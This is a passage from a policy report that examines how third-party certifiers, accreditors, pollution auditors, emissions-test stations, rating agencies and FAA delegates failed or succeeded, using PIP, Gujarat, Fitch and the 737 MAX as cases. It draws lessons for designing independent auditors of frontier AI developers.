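The main factual dispute is whether TÜV could have caught PIP from the paperwork. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen write that PIP kept its purchases of industrial gel out of the books and falsified invoices to show the expected amount of medical gel. If so, reading the invoices might not have exposed the fraud. The French courts later found otherwise. According to the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), a judgment of France's highest civil court, TÜV's auditors checked raw materials by examining purchase orders. From 2002 those orders showed too little NuSil gel for the number of implants PIP was making. In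 2004, the year TÜV certified the design, PIP bought none.

TÜV replied that nobody could have seen this at a glance. PIP bought seven other NuSil gels and made several kinds of implant. An auditor would have had to separate one gel and one product from the rest, allow for old stock and cancelled orders, and compare the totals. TÜV considered this an extra investigation, required only if it already suspected the gel. It also pointed to a French government report showing that rupture rates for PIP's implants stayed around the industry average from 2002 to 2007.

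The point about rupture rates is a good one, because injury statistics would have given no early warning. The other point is less convincing. Comparing purchases of the main ingredient with output is tedious but requires no special insight, and stockpiling would soon stop being a plausible explanation for a year without a single order. A similar check might work on a frontier developer, which could show its auditor one model while using another internally. The auditor could compare the computing power the company had used with the list of models it had declared.

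The auditors also repeatedly recorded faults in sterilisation and complaint handling, but played them down and recommended that PIP keep its certificate. Most of them worked for a subsidiary, TÜV Rheinland France, which had dealt with PIP since 1997 and also managed the commercial relationship, including the fee. The American regulator had sent PIP a warning letter about its saline implants in 2000, and the Australian regulator found faults at the factory in 2003. TÜV said that it had not known of the American letter.

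State inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010. From outside the site's fence, they saw containers labelled with a raw material they did not recognise. When they reached the containers a few minutes later, the labels had gone, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. They eventually found labels for Silop, an industrial silicone oil. Mas and a colleague told them the oil had gone into about a thousand samples.

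### Who paid for the failure

PIP had sold nearly a million implants by then. Estimates of the number of women affected range from about 300,000 (DW, *ECJ rules against woman given faulty breast implants*, 2017) to 400,000, most of them in Latin America (Le Quotidien du Médecin). PIP had used the two gels at random, so a woman could find out which she had only by having the implants removed. In November 2011 French ministers said that surgeons should offer removal even to women with no sign of a rupture, according to the French medicines regulator (ANSM, 2013). More than half of the 30,000 women with PIP implants in France had them removed. By 2015 the health authorities had recorded a problem such as a malfunction, leaking gel or inflammation in 7,500 of these women.

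PIP went into liquidation within two weeks of the inspection, which left the certifier as one of the few parties worth suing. Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received her implants in Germany in 2008, sued TÜV for 40,000 euros. The German courts rejected her claim. The appeal court reasoned that TÜV's job was to help a manufacturer meet the conditions for selling its product, so it owed nothing to patients. Germany's federal court then asked the EU's highest court what the directive required.

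According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice delivers its judgment in the case* (2017), notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records. But if evidence suggested that a device might break the rules, they had to take every step necessary to meet their obligations. The court also rejected the German appeal court's reasoning and held that certification exists to protect patients, but it left the question of who could claim damages to national law. DW reported that the court had ruled TÜV was not responsible, which goes further than the court did. Schmitt lost later in 2017, when the German federal court dismissed her claim.

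The French courts took ten years to reach a settled view. A commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013. An appeal court reversed this in July 2015. Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015) reported that hundreds of women might therefore have to repay their damages. In 2018 the Cour de cassation quashed the appeal court's decision and sent the case to Paris, according to the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021).

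Two appeal courts then ruled against TÜV in 2021. In *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021), the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence accepted claims from 13,456 women and confirmed provisional payments of 3,000 euros each, or about 40 million euros in total. It rejected claims from another 6,205 who could not show they had the certified model. The Paris court also found TÜV liable, but only from September 2006, when, in its view, the warning signs justified a surprise visit.

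In May 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld TÜV's liability in the Paris case but rejected the 2006 starting date, reasoning that if the gel orders were a warning sign, they had been one before then. In a parallel case, the Cour de cassation (2023) ruled that the lower court had set the date too early. The lower court had blamed TÜV for certification going back to April 2001, before the fraud began, even though it had found that the auditors should have spotted the discrepancy in November 2004. The judges also allowed claims from women outside the EU, because buyers in other countries had trusted the CE mark too. They sent the remaining questions to an appeal court in Lyon.

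TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) correctly notes that the criminal courts had recognised the certifier as a victim of PIP's fraud, but a victim of fraud can also have been negligent. In one group of 13 women whose injuries had been assessed individually, awards averaged 16,555 euros, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023).

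Holding an auditor liable thirteen years after the discovery probably does little to make later audits more careful, but it did get money to some of the victims. The FRONTIER Act would rule out even that compensation in a comparable American case, because its immunity covers careless auditors. The developer might not be able to pay either, since a company responsible for a billion-dollar disaster might be as insolvent as PIP.

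### A hip implant that did not exist

PIP deceived a well-known certifier, so it did not need to shop around for another. In 2012 the BMJ and the Daily Telegraph tested how easily a manufacturer could do so. Undercover reporters invented an all-metal hip replacement, modelled on one that its maker had recalled worldwide for safety reasons, and posed as a Chinese manufacturer. They presented it to 14 notified bodies in five countries and asked for quotations, according to Medical Xpress' *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (2012).

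The reporters' dossier stated that tests had found potentially toxic levels of metal ions in the body, Medindia reported. They made a full application to a Slovak certifier, which passed the design anyway. The reporters concluded that most notified bodies were reluctant to demand clinical data and lacked the capacity to test it against expert advice, according to Mesh Medical Device News Desk.

Deborah Cohen, who led the investigation for the BMJ, described a meeting in Seoul where four representatives of a certifier gave what was in effect a sales pitch for access to the European market. Other certifiers advertised themselves as cheap and fast. Some advised on how to present a product made elsewhere as locally manufactured, according to Fierce Biotech's *EU notified bodies accused of improperly competing for device business*.

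The reporters obtained a quotation, not a certificate, and they chose which 14 of the 78 certifiers to approach, so the rest may have been stricter. But a manufacturer with a dangerous product would also choose whom to approach, so it hardly matters how many certifiers would have refused the hip. One national authority had licensed a certifier that accepted it, and every other member state would have had to honour the certificate.

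### Raising the bar, and the shortage that followed

The EU began by checking the national authorities that license certifiers. From 2013, a Commission regulation required joint assessments, in which experts from the Commission and other member states join the authority when it examines a certifier. This meant an authority could no longer approve a local firm unobserved. Some certifiers lost part or all of their designation and others withdrew, and by 2017 about 60 were left.

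The Medical Device Regulation, adopted that year, kept notified bodies and the manufacturer's right to choose among them, but every certifier had to apply for a new licence and go through a joint assessment, even if it already held a licence under the old rules. Certifiers must now make a surprise visit to each manufacturer of higher-risk devices at least once every five years and test samples of its products. A manufacturer may not apply to two certifiers at once for the same assessment and must disclose earlier refusals, which makes it harder to shop around. Prescrire, a French medical journal, expected the stronger powers to take several years to have an effect.

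New licences came slowly:

| Date | Notified bodies for medical devices | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 78 | 1993 directive |
| 2017 | about 60 | 1993 directive, with joint assessments |
| January 2019 | 1 | 2017 regulation |
| May 2021 | 20 | 2017 regulation |
| End of 2022 | 36 | 2017 regulation |
| 2025 | about 50 | 2017 regulation |

TÜV Rheinland was among those that qualified. The regulation also made manufacturers obtain new certificates for devices already on sale, so fewer certifiers had to do more thorough work on a backlog of more than 20,000 old certificates. In January 2023, the Commission reported that manufacturers had filed 8,120 applications by October 2022 and certifiers had issued 1,990 certificates. A certificate commonly took 13 to 18 months. More than 17,000 old certificates were due to expire in the first five months of 2024, and hospitals faced losing devices that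 nobody had found unsafe.

The EU had already postponed the regulation's start from May 2020 to May 2021 because of the pandemic. In March 2023 it gave way and extended the May 2024 deadline for older devices to the end of 2027 for the riskiest types and the end of 2028 for others, if the manufacturer had applied to a certifier in time. As a result, some devices approved under the rules that failed in the PIP case may still be on sale more than 17 years after the case was discovered. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a simpler regulation, which would, among other things, end the five-year limit on certificates and replace routine renewal with periodic reviews in proportion to risk. The European Parliament and the Council must both agree to the changes.

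The hip investigation suggests that some certifiers deserved to lose their licences, so the EU was probably right to tighten them. Its mistake was more one of timing. The EU made certifiers requalify while giving them all the existing devices to recertify, and it set the deadline before it knew how many certifiers would pass. Once patients depended on the devices, it could not credibly enforce that deadline.

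The FRONTIER Act avoids part of this problem, because no developer's deadline starts until an IVO is available. But officials who want the scheme to begin would be tempted to license a weak applicant. The yearly report to Congress on IVO capacity could at least give early warning of a shortage.

### Hospital accreditation in the United States

Medicare, the federal health insurance for older Americans, pays only hospitals that meet its "conditions of participation", which cover areas such as nursing, infection control and fire safety. State inspectors can check a hospital on behalf of the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, or the hospital can pay a private accreditor that CMS has approved. If the hospital passes the accreditor's inspection, the law treats it as meeting the conditions, an arrangement called deemed status. Most hospitals choose accreditation,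 and most of those use the Joint Commission, a non-profit organisation founded in 1951.

Congress wrote the Joint Commission's role into the 1965 Medicare statute, so for decades CMS did not really license the organisation and could not revoke its role for poor work. Congress removed this privilege in 2008, and the Joint Commission has since had to apply for approval like its competitors.

CMS regularly tests accreditors' work with second, independent inspections, which Europe lacked in the PIP years. In these validation surveys, state inspectors visit a sample of accredited hospitals within 60 days of the accreditor's visit, and CMS compares the findings. The Government Accountability Office examined 500 of these surveys in a 2004 report, *CMS Needs Additional Authority to Adequately Oversee Patient Safety in Hospitals*. State inspectors had found serious deficiencies, meaning breaches of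 a Medicare condition, at 157 of the hospitals. The Joint Commission had found none at 123 of them, or 78 percent.

Later figures were no better. ProPublica reported in 2017, using CMS data, that state inspectors had revisited 103 acute-care hospitals in 2014 and found 41 serious deficiencies, 39 of which accreditors had missed.

Accreditors object that a hospital can change between two visits and that two inspection teams will always notice different things. Many of the mismatches also concern the building, especially fire safety, and have little bearing on the quality of treatment. These are fair reasons not to treat every mismatch as an accreditor's mistake, but they don't easily explain 39 out of 41. A problem serious enough to breach a Medicare condition will seldom have appeared in the previous 60 days, and fire safety is part of what hospitals pay accreditors to check.

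*Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam and colleagues, BMJ, 2018) compared patient outcomes at 3,337 accredited hospitals with those at 1,063 hospitals inspected by state agencies. The study used Medicare records of about 4.2 million patients aged 65 or over who were admitted for 15 common medical conditions or six common kinds of surgery, and it adjusted for differences between patients and hospitals.

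| Outcome | Accredited | State-inspected |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Medical patients at accredited hospitals were readmitted significantly less often than those at other hospitals, but patients rated the accredited hospitals significantly lower. The difference in deaths among medical patients did not meet the significance threshold that the researchers had set in advance. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission did no better than those accredited by its competitors.

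This is weak evidence against accreditation, because every hospital in the study had some inspector. It suggests that private accreditors and state agencies protect patients about equally well, which could mean that both are effective or that neither has much effect. The study was also observational. State-inspected hospitals tend to be smaller and more rural, and statistical adjustment may not fully correct for that. The results do undermine the idea that a hospital becomes much safer by paying for the best-known accreditor.

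CMS has also worried about accreditors selling advice to the hospitals they inspect. The Joint Commission has an affiliate that advises hospitals on how to pass inspections, so the same group can earn money from preparing a hospital and from judging it. In February 2024 CMS proposed to bar accreditors from selling such advice to a hospital before its first inspection or in the 12 months before a repeat one. The proposal would also require accreditors with poor results in validation surveys to publish a plan for improvement. The Joint Commission says that a firewall separates its two businesses and that its inspectors do not know which hospitals have bought advice. That can keep an inspector from favouring a particular client, but the parent organisation still knows that it earns money from both businesses.

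CMS can now withdraw an accreditor's approval, but using that power against the largest, the Joint Commission, would be hard. The Joint Commission accredited 2,847 of the hospitals in Lam's study, while all its competitors together accredited 490. If it lost its approval, state agencies and those competitors would have to take on its hospitals, or Medicare would have to stop paying hospitals that millions of patients use. The first AI auditors could become just as hard to remove if only one or two qualify.

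## When the audited company chooses and pays its auditor

PIP chose and paid its certifier, TÜV Rheinland, and American hospitals choose and pay their accreditors. Under most of the American AI bills, developers would also choose and pay their IVOs. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* calls this a key design flaw, because an IVO that depends on developers' fees has an incentive to be lenient with them, and proposes mandatory insurance instead. The strength of that incentive depends on what else the auditor could lose.

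### A condition for honest reporting

Imagine that an auditor has found a serious fault and must decide whether to report it or pass the company anyway. An honest report might lose it the client. A false pass might bring a penalty and the loss of its licence. The decision then turns on six quantities:

- F, the future fees from this client;
- k, the added chance of losing the client after an adverse report;
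- q, the chance that someone detects a false pass;
- L, the penalty for a detected false pass;
- V, the profit from all the auditor's other clients;
- r, the chance that detection leads to revocation.

The expected cost of honesty is kF, and the expected cost of a false pass is q(L + rV). Honesty therefore pays when

q(L + rV) ≥ kF.

Suppose that the client's future fees are worth $10 million to the auditor and that an adverse report adds 50 percentage points to the chance of losing them. Honesty then costs the auditor $5 million on average. Suppose also that an auditor caught misreporting pays a $1 million penalty and, if its license is revoked, loses $40 million in profit from other clients. If detection always leads to revocation, being caught costs $41 million, and honesty is more profitable once the chance of detection exceeds about 12% (5 divided by 41). If only one detection in ten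 leads to revocation, the expected loss from being caught falls to $5 million, so honesty breaks even only if detection is certain. If the agency assigns the auditor and the client cannot replace it, an adverse report doesn't put the fees at risk, and any chance of detection makes honesty more profitable.

In this example, the threat of losing the licence deters the auditor far more than the penalty does. A $1 million penalty alone could never outweigh a $5 million loss, however good the inspectors were. An agency that detects false passes but is unwilling to revoke a licence therefore loses most of its power over the auditor. Medicare would be in roughly that position with the Joint Commission, because it would struggle to move the hospitals the commission accredits to another accreditor.

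The model is an illustration with invented figures. In it, the auditor cares only about money. It also leaves out that an auditor whose licence is revoked loses every client, including the lenient one. Counting that loss would lower the two thresholds to about 10% and 83%, which wouldn't change the conclusion much. A more serious omission is the money an auditor can save by not doing the work at all, which mattered a great deal in India.

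The setting resembles Jean Tirole's 1986 model, in which a principal hires a supervisor to watch an agent, and the agent can make a side deal with the supervisor. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) applies the idea to car emissions tests, where the state is the principal, the testing station is the supervisor and the car's owner is the agent. The side deal can be as simple as the owner bringing the car back next year, without a bribe or even a conversation. A secret payment would add to kF and make honesty even harder.

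In Roland Strausz's 2005 article on honest certification, a certifier turns down a bribe only if its future profits from honest work are worth more than the bribe. Honest certification therefore needs high fees, and it tends towards monopoly because a certifier with more business has more to lose. Competition may not make audits both cheap and good, since a price war between auditors would reduce the profits that make a licence worth protecting.

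### An auditor with a handful of clients

If each client is worth $10 million to the auditor, the example describes an auditor with five clients. The result is very sensitive to that number:

| Other clients | Profit from them (V) | Detection needed if revocation always follows | Detection needed if revocation follows one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $200 million | 2.5% | 24% |
| 4 | $40 million | 12% | 100% |
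| 2 | $20 million | 24% | cannot be enough |
| none | $0 | cannot be enough | cannot be enough |

Frontier auditors would be near the bottom of this table. Six companies signed the White House accord, so if two IVOs split them equally, each would have three clients. A large accounting firm could have thousands of other clients, but it could still do their accounts if it lost its IVO licence, so most of that income would not count towards V. The FRONTIER Act would also keep L low, because it shields IVOs from nearly all lawsuits.

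A small market changes the other quantities too. With only two licensed auditors, the agency would hesitate to revoke either licence, which lowers r. Having few developers also weakens an auditor's independence. They know one another well, so a harsh report on one could worry the rest, and the auditor might fear losing more than one contract. But a developer that must have an audit and can choose between only two auditors cannot easily leave a strict one, so having few auditors may strengthen their independence.

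Governments have often done more of the checking themselves in small, dangerous industries. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing regimes, most of them American. Public bodies were more involved where a few firms dominated the market, the risks were severe or uncertain, the information was sensitive and the checks were expensive. In aviation, public bodies help to design the audit, collect the evidence and judge it. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body only judges the auditors.

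On this basis, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests of AI models, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. Private firms could handle more routine audits of governance and security under public oversight. However, the comparison shows how industries divide the work, not which division works best. A government that follows the recommendation would also need expert staff, whose scarcity is a main argument for private auditors.

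### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required yearly audits of factories with high potential to pollute. The factory hires and pays an auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the pollutants in the factory's wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. On paper the scheme had sensible safeguards: audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification.

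The board, the auditors and the plants all agreed that, in practice, the reports were unreliable, according to *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit. Visiting a textile plant, the most common kind in the area, and analysing its samples properly would have cost about 40,000 rupees. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

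With the board's cooperation, the researchers ran a two-year experiment on all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly placed 233 plants under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit and leave a small profit.
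- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks, in which they measured the same pollutants at the same places, on a random 20% of the auditors' readings. Half of these visits took place within ten days of the audit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

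Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants still audited under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for soot and dust from boilers, and that 73% were in a narrow band just below it. The back-checks found 19% in that band and 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the audit readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

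False passes were about 80% less common under the new rules, but auditors still put 39% of boiler readings in the narrow band below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks. The improvement does not seem to come from better auditors joining the scheme. Fifteen audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the second year, and the same firm reported more pollution at plants it had been assigned than at plants that had hired it. This suggests that a government cannot solve the problem by licensing only people of good character.

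The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at 408 plants and found that it averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules, or roughly a fifth of the typical spread between readings. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the estimate comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11.

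The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution, so the share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose. These plants probably cut the most because the board was most likely to act against them. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where the excess was less than half the limit. More honest audits made plants change their behaviour where they expected the board to act on the results. An accurate IVO report might do less, since the FRONTIER Act does not itself require developers to fix what the auditor finds.

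The experiment's main weakness is that it tested the four changes together. The sample was too small to test each one separately, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from assigning the auditors, paying them centrally or checking their work. The auditors' readings rose sharply when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the bonus helped, although other things could have changed at the same time. Auditors who had recently been back-checked also reported more accurately at plants under the old rules, presumably because they realised that those plants could be checked too.

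Duflo and colleagues doubt that any one part would have worked well alone. If plants still chose their auditors, a name for leniency would remain valuable despite the back-checks. If the fee did not cover the cost of sampling, an assigned auditor would still have a reason to invent the results. And without checks, auditors could simply keep the higher fee. This corrects the simple condition above. If c is the money an auditor saves by making up its findings, honesty requires

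q(L + rV) ≥ kF + c.

Assignment removes kF but leaves c, so an assigned auditor still needs checking.

The researchers also warn that the results cover only two years and that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors. They estimate the benefits at $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300, but call the figures far from definitive.

Pollution is also unusually easy to check, because two people can measure the same chimney with the same equipment and compare the numbers. A second team could repeat a test of whether an AI model helps with biological weapons, but it could not measure whether a developer's governance is adequate in the same way. Annual reassignment would also suit AI less well. The researchers suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs a long time to learn a client's books, and a frontier developer's systems are surely harder to learn than a textile plant's boiler.

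### What competition does to car emissions tests

Most American states that require emissions tests license private garages to do them. A garage can gain by wrongly failing a car, because it can sell the owner repairs, or by wrongly passing one, because an owner whose car passes is more likely to come back.

Inspectors chosen and paid by the customer seem to put keeping that customer ahead of testing strictly. *An Empirical Examination of Moral Hazard in the Vehicle Inspection Market* (Hubbard 1998) used records of individual tests in California to study whether garages helped cars to pass. State officials had also tested about 2,500 randomly chosen cars a year at the roadside, with no consequences for the driver. Private inspectors cut the share of failures from about 40% to about 20%, according to the summary in *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* (Hubbard 2001). Dealerships, however,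 did not help newer cars under warranty to pass. The owners of those cars had little to lose from a failed test because the warranty covered the repairs.

The later paper comes close to measuring k. Drivers were 30% more likely to return to a station that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. Failing one more car per month would eventually cost a station about $98 in monthly inspection revenue and $47 in profit, so stations were under pressure to pass cars even without threats from drivers.

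Stricter standards did not reliably help either. Pierce and Snyder's *Discretion and manipulation by experts* found that when a state tightened its emissions limits, over half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately. Manipulated tests are a more likely explanation than a sudden increase in repairs.

Bennett and colleagues studied the effect of competition using 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 stations in New York State from 2007 to 2010. Stations could not compete on price because the state fixed it. Each extra rival within 0.2 miles raised a station's pass rate by a little under 0.1 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so with each extra rival a station passed roughly one in every hundred cars it would otherwise have failed.

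Crowded areas might differ from quiet ones in other ways, but the study has several good checks on this. Stations that tested only their owner's fleet, such as police cars or utility vans, did not become more lenient when there were more stations nearby. Competition also had little effect on leniency towards cars from 2001 onwards, whose test is harder to manipulate. New stations responded about four times as strongly to nearby rivals as established ones, presumably because they had customers to win and could not offer a lower price.

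New York's regulators carried out nearly 7,000 audits of stations in 2010, some of them undercover, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109 more. The state had thousands of stations, so it could close dozens and drivers could still use the others. Yet even this enforcement had not removed the effect of competition.

In Chile, the effect of a new rival was far larger. The government decides by public tender how many firms may test cars in each local market, and about half of the markets have only one. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) used over 15 million tests of older vehicles and found that when a new competitor entered, the chance of passing the combined emissions and safety inspection at an existing station rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The pass rate for the emissions test alone rose by about five points from 90%, so stations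 rejected about half as many polluting cars as before. Pass rates began to rise two quarters before the rival opened, perhaps because stations were already building a reputation for easy passes. Air pollution in these markets rose by about 20%, but there was no sign of more traffic accidents.

The largest jump came when a monopoly gained its first rival, and each further competitor added less. Barahona and colleagues think this explains the small effects in New York and California, where most stations already had many rivals. When they applied the New York method to Santiago, a competitive market, they also found almost no effect. If they are right, studies of crowded markets greatly understate the harm done by the first rival. This matters for AI because a country that moves from one licensed auditor to two might see most of the damage at that step.

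They conclude that each market should have one station operator, chosen by competitive tender. Drivers could then no longer seek out a more lenient station, but firms would still compete for the concession. They estimate that the current system raises vehicle emissions by 31% in Santiago and 19% elsewhere, compared with a single operator in every market. An alternative would be to assign drivers to stations and charge those who want to switch. They doubt that heavier punishment would solve the problem, because no penalty harsher than losing the concession seems credible, and enforcement works less well when many firms cheat in the same way.

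A monopoly suits car tests better than AI audits. Car-testing technology is fairly standard, so the state knows what it is buying and can replace the operator at the next tender. Nobody yet knows how to audit a frontier developer well, and a single auditor could keep using poor methods for years with no others to compare them against. Assigning each developer one of several auditors might preserve some variety in methods without letting developers choose their own auditor.

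Hadfield and Clark intend to keep private regulators from competing on strictness. The emissions studies suggest this would be hard, because the testing stations' customers wanted leniency. A good measure of the final outcome might prevent such competition, but states with emissions tests relied on the stations for the measurements.

### How credit ratings became legally necessary

Credit rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to default on its debts. Investors once paid for these ratings. In the early 1970s, as cheap photocopying made it harder to stop readers from sharing the ratings, the agencies began charging the borrowers instead, whose borrowing costs fall when they get a better rating.

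Official recognition then gave the agencies some business that did not depend on their ratings being accurate. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) describes how American rules barred some investors from holding bonds rated below a certain level, known as investment grade. The amount of capital that banks and insurers had to set aside also depended on the ratings of the securities they held. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, decided whose ratings counted by designating "nationally recognized" agencies. By 2008 there were ten, but Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch had over 90% of the market.

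The law professor Frank Partnoy calls what credit rating agencies sell a "regulatory licence". A borrower needs a rating to raise money from investors who could not legally buy its debt without one, even if nobody learns anything from the rating. An agency can therefore keep its customers after losing much of its credibility.

An IVO would sell something similar, whether the law requires developers to hire one, as the FRONTIER Act would, or rewards them for doing so, as Ball's scheme would. In both cases the government creates demand for the auditor's work, and only the government can ensure that the work is worth having.

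### What Fitch's growth did to ratings

For decades Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the credit rating business, and politicians and regulators hoped that more competition would improve it. Fitch had been a much smaller agency, but its share of corporate bond ratings in a typical industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007. It grew faster in some industries than in others, and Becker and Milbourn used these differences to test how the two older agencies responded.

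Ratings from Moody's and Standard & Poor's got worse as Fitch's market share grew. They drifted upwards, matched the interest rates that investors demanded less closely, and became worse at predicting default. In one calculation using Standard & Poor's ratings, in industries where Fitch had a low share, firms rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as investment-grade firms. Where Fitch had a high share, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

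Defaults do not seem to have been harder to predict in the industries where Fitch grew fastest. Accounting figures predicted default no worse there, and Fitch's share did not rise or fall with those industries' borrowing or profits. Borrowers shopping for the best grade does not explain the result well either, since Moody's and Standard & Poor's rated essentially all publicly issued American corporate bonds, whether or not the borrower paid. The evidence is still observational and covers only ordinary corporate bonds.

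The mortgage-backed securities at the centre of the 2008 crisis were more open to ratings shopping. Outsiders lacked the public data to rate them, so an issuer could avoid an unwanted rating by withholding information. Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes a statement that issuers gave the work to whichever agency demanded the least extra protection for investors in return for the top grade, and that "ratings quality has surprisingly few friends". A frontier developer is more like these issuers than like an ordinary company with public accounts, because an auditor can learn little about an unreleased model without the developer's help.

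### When reputation keeps an auditor honest

The standard reply to this conflict of interest is that an auditor has every reason to protect its reputation, which is its main asset. A certificate is worthless if it comes from a firm known to certify anyone who pays. Standard & Poor's reportedly argued in June 2007 that "reputation is more important than revenues".

Becker and Milbourn cite a 2003 study by Covitz and Harrison, which found that concern for reputation outweighed conflicts of interest at Moody's and Standard & Poor's between 1997 and 2002. Fitch was still gaining market share for much of that period. The study is compatible with Becker and Milbourn's own finding if concern for reputation restrains an agency while it expects large future profits, and weakens as rivals reduce those profits. Strausz's argument would also predict this pattern.

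More competition sometimes helps. One study found that insurance companies' ratings became more informative after Standard & Poor's began to compete with the only agency that had rated them. Competition also seems to improve stock analysts' forecasts. The investors who use those forecasts indirectly pay for them, and events soon show whether the forecasts were right. A bond, however, may have 10 or 20 years to run after its first rating, so a lenient agency can collect fees for a long time before anyone can prove it wrong.

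Reputation therefore works best when the people who rely on an audit also choose the auditor, and when mistakes come to light quickly. It can also work under other conditions. Duflo and colleagues report some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy charged more even in Gujarat's corrupted market, and they think that concentrated markets give auditors better incentives. But they add, citing recent American history, that concentration is not enough without regulatory oversight.

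Frontier AI meets few of these conditions. The developer chooses the auditor, and a false pass may go unnoticed for years. A public failure would still badly damage an auditor's reputation. Some developers will also want a strict auditor to reassure business customers or governments, but those with the most to hide are the least likely to want one.

Under Ball's rule, an auditor's clients lose their legal protection if the auditor loses its licence. This is meant to make them prefer a strict auditor. It could lower k, and perhaps make it negative, if developers came to see an occasional adverse report as a sign that their certificate was safe. But the rule would only have this effect if developers believed that the commission would revoke the licence and strip several of the country's most important companies of their protection on the same day.

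## When the regulator depends on the industry's experts: aircraft certification

TÜV Rheinland and Gujarat's pollution auditors were paid by the companies they audited, but they were separate firms. In American aviation, the manufacturer's own employees do most of the checking. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify every new aircraft design before anyone can sell it, and the law lets the agency delegate much of this work to qualified private persons. Boeing employees did a large part of it for the 737 MAX. Two of these planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

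### From individual engineers to a delegated company

The FAA has delegated some of its checks for more than 50 years. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes the older system, in which the FAA appointed engineers individually. Some worked for a manufacturer and others were independent consultants, and each dealt regularly with an FAA official who oversaw their work.

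In 2005 the FAA created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which gives the authority to a company as a whole. The company then appoints and manages the engineers who use it. Boeing had about 1,500 of them, then called authorized representatives. They communicated with the FAA's specialists through Boeing's managers and advisers, partly because the specialists had been getting too many inquiries.

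A manufacturer has to show that its design meets the rules, and the FAA has to find that it does, though a delegated engineer can make that finding on the FAA's behalf. The FAA was supposed to delegate familiar, low-risk work and keep whatever was new or critical to safety. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft.

Delegation differs from licensing an outside auditor. An IVO would have its own managers, payroll and opinion. A delegated engineer uses the government's authority but is paid by the company under examination, whose managers decide on promotions. The engineer has no other clients, so in the earlier condition for honest reporting, V is zero and F is the engineer's whole career. A former Boeing safety engineer told the Seattle Times that engineers under the old system expected to lose their livelihood if they didn't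 decide as the FAA would, and that this check no longer existed.

In return, the FAA is supposed to get inside knowledge. Boeing's delegated engineers worked alongside the people who designed and tested the aircraft, whereas PIP's auditors saw what the company showed them on agreed dates.

### How the FAA lost track of the flight control software

In 2011 Boeing decided to put larger engines on its existing 737 to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. It mounted them higher and further forward, which made the nose tend to rise too far in some manoeuvres. Software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) corrected this by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down, without any command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor measuring the angle of the oncoming air. In both crashes that sensor gave false readings and MCAS repeatedly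 pushed the nose down, more than 20 times on the first of the two flights.

Boeing wanted pilots of the older 737 to be able to switch to the MAX after a short course, without time in a simulator. A new flight control function put that at risk. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure traced what Boeing's staff knew and how much of it reached the FAA:

| Date | What happened at Boeing | What reached the FAA |
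|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator takes more than 10 seconds to respond to a false activation and finds the result "catastrophic" | Nothing |
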